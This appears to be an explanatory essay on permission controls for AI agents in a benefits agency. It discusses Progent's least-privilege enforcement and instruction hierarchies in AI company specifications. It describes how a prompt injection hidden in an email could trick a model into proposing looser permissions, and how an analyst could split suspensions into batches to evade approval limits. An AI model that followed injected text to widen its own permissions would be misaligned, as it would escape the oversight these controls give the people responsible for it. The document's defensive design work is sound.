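Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and tested Progent, a program that enforces least privilege. It checks every action an agent attempts against a list of rules and blocks any action that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its use, such as "allow messages if the recipient is Alice".

A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This is risky, because a prompt injection hidden in an email could trick the model into proposing looser rules. A conventional program therefore compares the old and new rules by formal logic. If *A*(*P*) is the set of actions that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

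*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. If an agent may message only Alice, for instance, a rule that also let it message Bob would be an expansion.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Progent reduced the success rate of prompt-injection attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. The researchers assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, so the improvement did not depend on users rejecting bad requests. But the agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models resist such attacks better on their own.

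An organisation can also set permanent rules that override those for a particular task, so that nobody lower down can undo a prohibition. These rules still have to be correct, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand. It also points out that hostile text could lead Progent to relax its limits. The formal comparison would flag such a change, but a careless approver could still accept it.

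Progent's rules have a more important gap for an agency that handles thousands of cases. They check each action separately and keep no running total, so a rule that allows an agent to change up to 99 cases in one action would allow it to do so ten times. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a system that checks each transaction against both an individual and a cumulative limit, and reserves part of the cumulative limit before the transaction goes ahead. Without the reservation, ten requests arriving at the same moment could each be checked against a total of zero and approved.

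### How AI models rank instructions

AI companies also train their models to give some people's instructions more weight than others'. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, names three parties: Anthropic, "operators" and users. An operator here is a company or person that builds a product on the model, not an employee who runs a system from day to day. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the same party a developer.

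| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that no customer can remove | Hard constraints | Root-level rules |
| Company that deploys the model | "Operator" | "Developer" |
| Person who uses the product | User | User |
| How the model should settle conflicts | Overall judgment, giving safety and ethics general priority | The instruction with the higher authority level prevails |

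OpenAI and Anthropic both generally give a deploying company more authority than its users, within limits that the AI company sets. OpenAI relies more on formal levels. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for insulting jokes about himself. The model should write them, because his request ranks above the policy against abuse. It should refuse a user who asks for help with a bomb, because neither users nor developers can override that prohibition. Anthropic prefers judgment to strict rules in most situations, but its constitution says that clear rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious.

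Neither ranking distinguishes a junior employee from a senior one. A benefits agency counts as one deploying company, and whoever writes its standing instructions to the model writes with the agency's full authority. The model has no reason to give a newly hired analyst's instructions less weight than the director's. The agency therefore has to control who can edit the instructions. It should also enforce its most important limits outside the model, since Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

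### A design for a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency has 40,000 cases and an AI agent that reads files, drafts letters, and can suspend or restore payments. Its fraud-scoring program uses a cut-off of 90. The agency adopts these rules:

| Change | Who may make it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One case | A caseworker | A written reason |
| 2 to 100 cases in a day | A caseworker with a team leader's agreement | A written reason and a list of the cases |
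| More than 100 cases in a day | A named senior official | A written reason and an estimate of the effects |
| A cut-off or prompt | A named senior official | A numbered version, tested on past cases first |
| A pause | Any employee | None; it takes effect at once |

Nobody may set a cut-off or prompt if their pay or appraisal depends on the number of cases opened, suspended or closed. This applies to the senior official too, because a target for total savings creates the same temptation as a quota.

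The agent has only the permissions of the caseworker it works for, and any agent it calls has the same limits. The first agent can't edit its own prompt, the cut-off or the record of changes. A pause stops new suspensions but not payments. Only the senior official can lift it, and must first reply in writing to the employee's concern. Colleen Taylor, the Australian compliance officer who reported false debts, could only write to her superiors while the department continued to issue them.

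### A request to lower the cut-off

The investigators have cleared their queue, and an analyst wants to lower the cut-off from 90 to 75. Her manager judges her by the number of new cases, so she may propose the change but not make it. The request goes through four steps:

1. The analyst submits a new version of the settings with her reason. The old version stays in force.
2. The program rescores all 40,000 cases and finds that the change would add 990 people.
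3. Investigators test the new cut-off on past cases.
4. The senior official reads the results and decides.

Step 3 is hard because the agency has only ever investigated people who scored above the old cut-off of 90. It doesn't know how many of those between 75 and 90 were committing fraud, so it can't judge the new cut-off from its records. The agency takes a random sample of 200 past cases from that range, and investigators read the complete files. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 67 hours, or less than two days for five people.

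They find fraud in 48 of the 200 files, or 24%. If the current cases are similar, about 240 of the 990 extra people are committing fraud and 750 are not. The margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the number committing fraud is probably between 180 and 300. Even if it is 300, more than two-thirds of the extra suspensions would be of honest people.

The official refuses to suspend anyone who scores between 75 and 90, but lets the agency send them a letter asking for a recent payslip. The permission expires after 30 days unless she renews it. The record includes her name, the test results and both versions of the settings.

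A new prompt needs a different test, because changing the wording can change what counts as a match. The agency would run the old and new prompts on the same past cases and list those where the answers differed. The official would then read a sample and decide which answers fit the law. If the humanities endowment had done this with Fox's question, it would have seen that "relate at all to DEI" covered a museum's heating system.

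### Ten changes of 99 cases

The analyst could try to get the same result without changing the cut-off. She sorts the claimants by score, takes the 990 people between 75 and 90, and asks the agent to suspend them in ten batches of 99. A busy team leader approves each batch. If the software checks each batch separately against the limit of 100, all ten pass, and 990 people lose their income without the senior official knowing.

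The limit therefore has to apply to the total. If *C*₁ is the set of cases in the first request, *C*₂ the set in the second and so on, the software should count the cases in

*C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₖ,

which includes each case once however many requests it appears in. The total is 99 after the first batch. The second would raise it to 198, so the software holds that batch until the official has approved it.

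A daily total can still miss an analyst who suspends 99 people a day for ten working days. The agency could add a limit of 300 related cases in any 30 days, which would stop her on the fourth day, when the total would reach 396. She could also ask nine colleagues to submit a batch each, so the software should count all employees' related cases together.

The software also can't just count every change in the agency. If 250 caseworkers each correct four unrelated cases in an ordinary day, they make 1,000 changes. The software has to group changes that have a common cause, such as the same range of scores, the same prompt or the same task given to an agent. Someone could hide the connection by inventing a different reason for each case, so the agency would also have to watch for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in suspensions of people who score below 90.

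Under a similar count, the Israeli officer's 1,200 new names would have gone to a superior for approval. The superior might have approved them all, given the demand for more strikes, but a senior officer would then have made the decision.

### Delay, local knowledge and weak approval

Some fraud continues during testing. If each of the 240 fraudsters collects €200 a week, every week of delay costs the agency €48,000. Suspending all 990 people at once would stop that loss but would also withhold €150,000 a week from 750 honest claimants. In this example the delay is clearly worthwhile, though it might not be if the sample had found fraud in 90% of the files.

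Emergencies need a faster procedure. The official could approve an untested cut-off for 48 hours, after which the old one would return automatically. Meta had good reason to act quickly in October 2023, but its lower cut-off for Palestinian comments may have lasted up to 14 months.

The rules can also prevent staff from using what they know. Suppose a factory's payroll error makes 150 of its workers look like fraudsters. A caseworker who knows the factory spots the mistake in an afternoon, but restoring 150 payments requires approval from the senior official, who is away until Monday. The agency should let a team leader restore any number of payments and require the official's approval only for suspensions. Progent makes a similar distinction between narrowing and expansion. But which change is safer depends on the system. At a child-abuse hotline, dropping 150 reports at once could be more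 dangerous than investigating them.

Caseworkers who rarely decide anything may also lose the ability to recognise a bad decision. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an AI could do, to keep their skills up. The agency could have caseworkers decide some cases before they see the score, which would also provide an independent check on the program.

Senior officials may approve the requests sent up to them with as little scrutiny as junior staff would. An official who receives two requests a week can read the test results and some of the files. If she receives 40 a day and has five hours for them, she can spend seven and a half minutes on each. The limit of 100 cases should therefore be high enough to keep requests rare, and the agency could occasionally send her a deliberately flawed request to see whether she refuses it.

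Green's objection applies to the approving official's signature as much as to a caseworker's, since it could reassure the public without protecting anyone. Her task is more manageable, because she judges one change, with evidence about its effects, instead of hundreds of separate cases. But the agency's leaders can still appoint an official who always agrees, or rewrite the rules. In Australia, ministers and senior officials chose to rely on averaged incomes. An agency's internal permissions cannot restrain the people who control the agency, which is a good reason to adopt Green's requirement of outside approval for new systems and extend it to major changes. The agency could publish each new cut-off with its test results, so that an elected body could see, for example, that 750 of the 990 people affected were probably honest.
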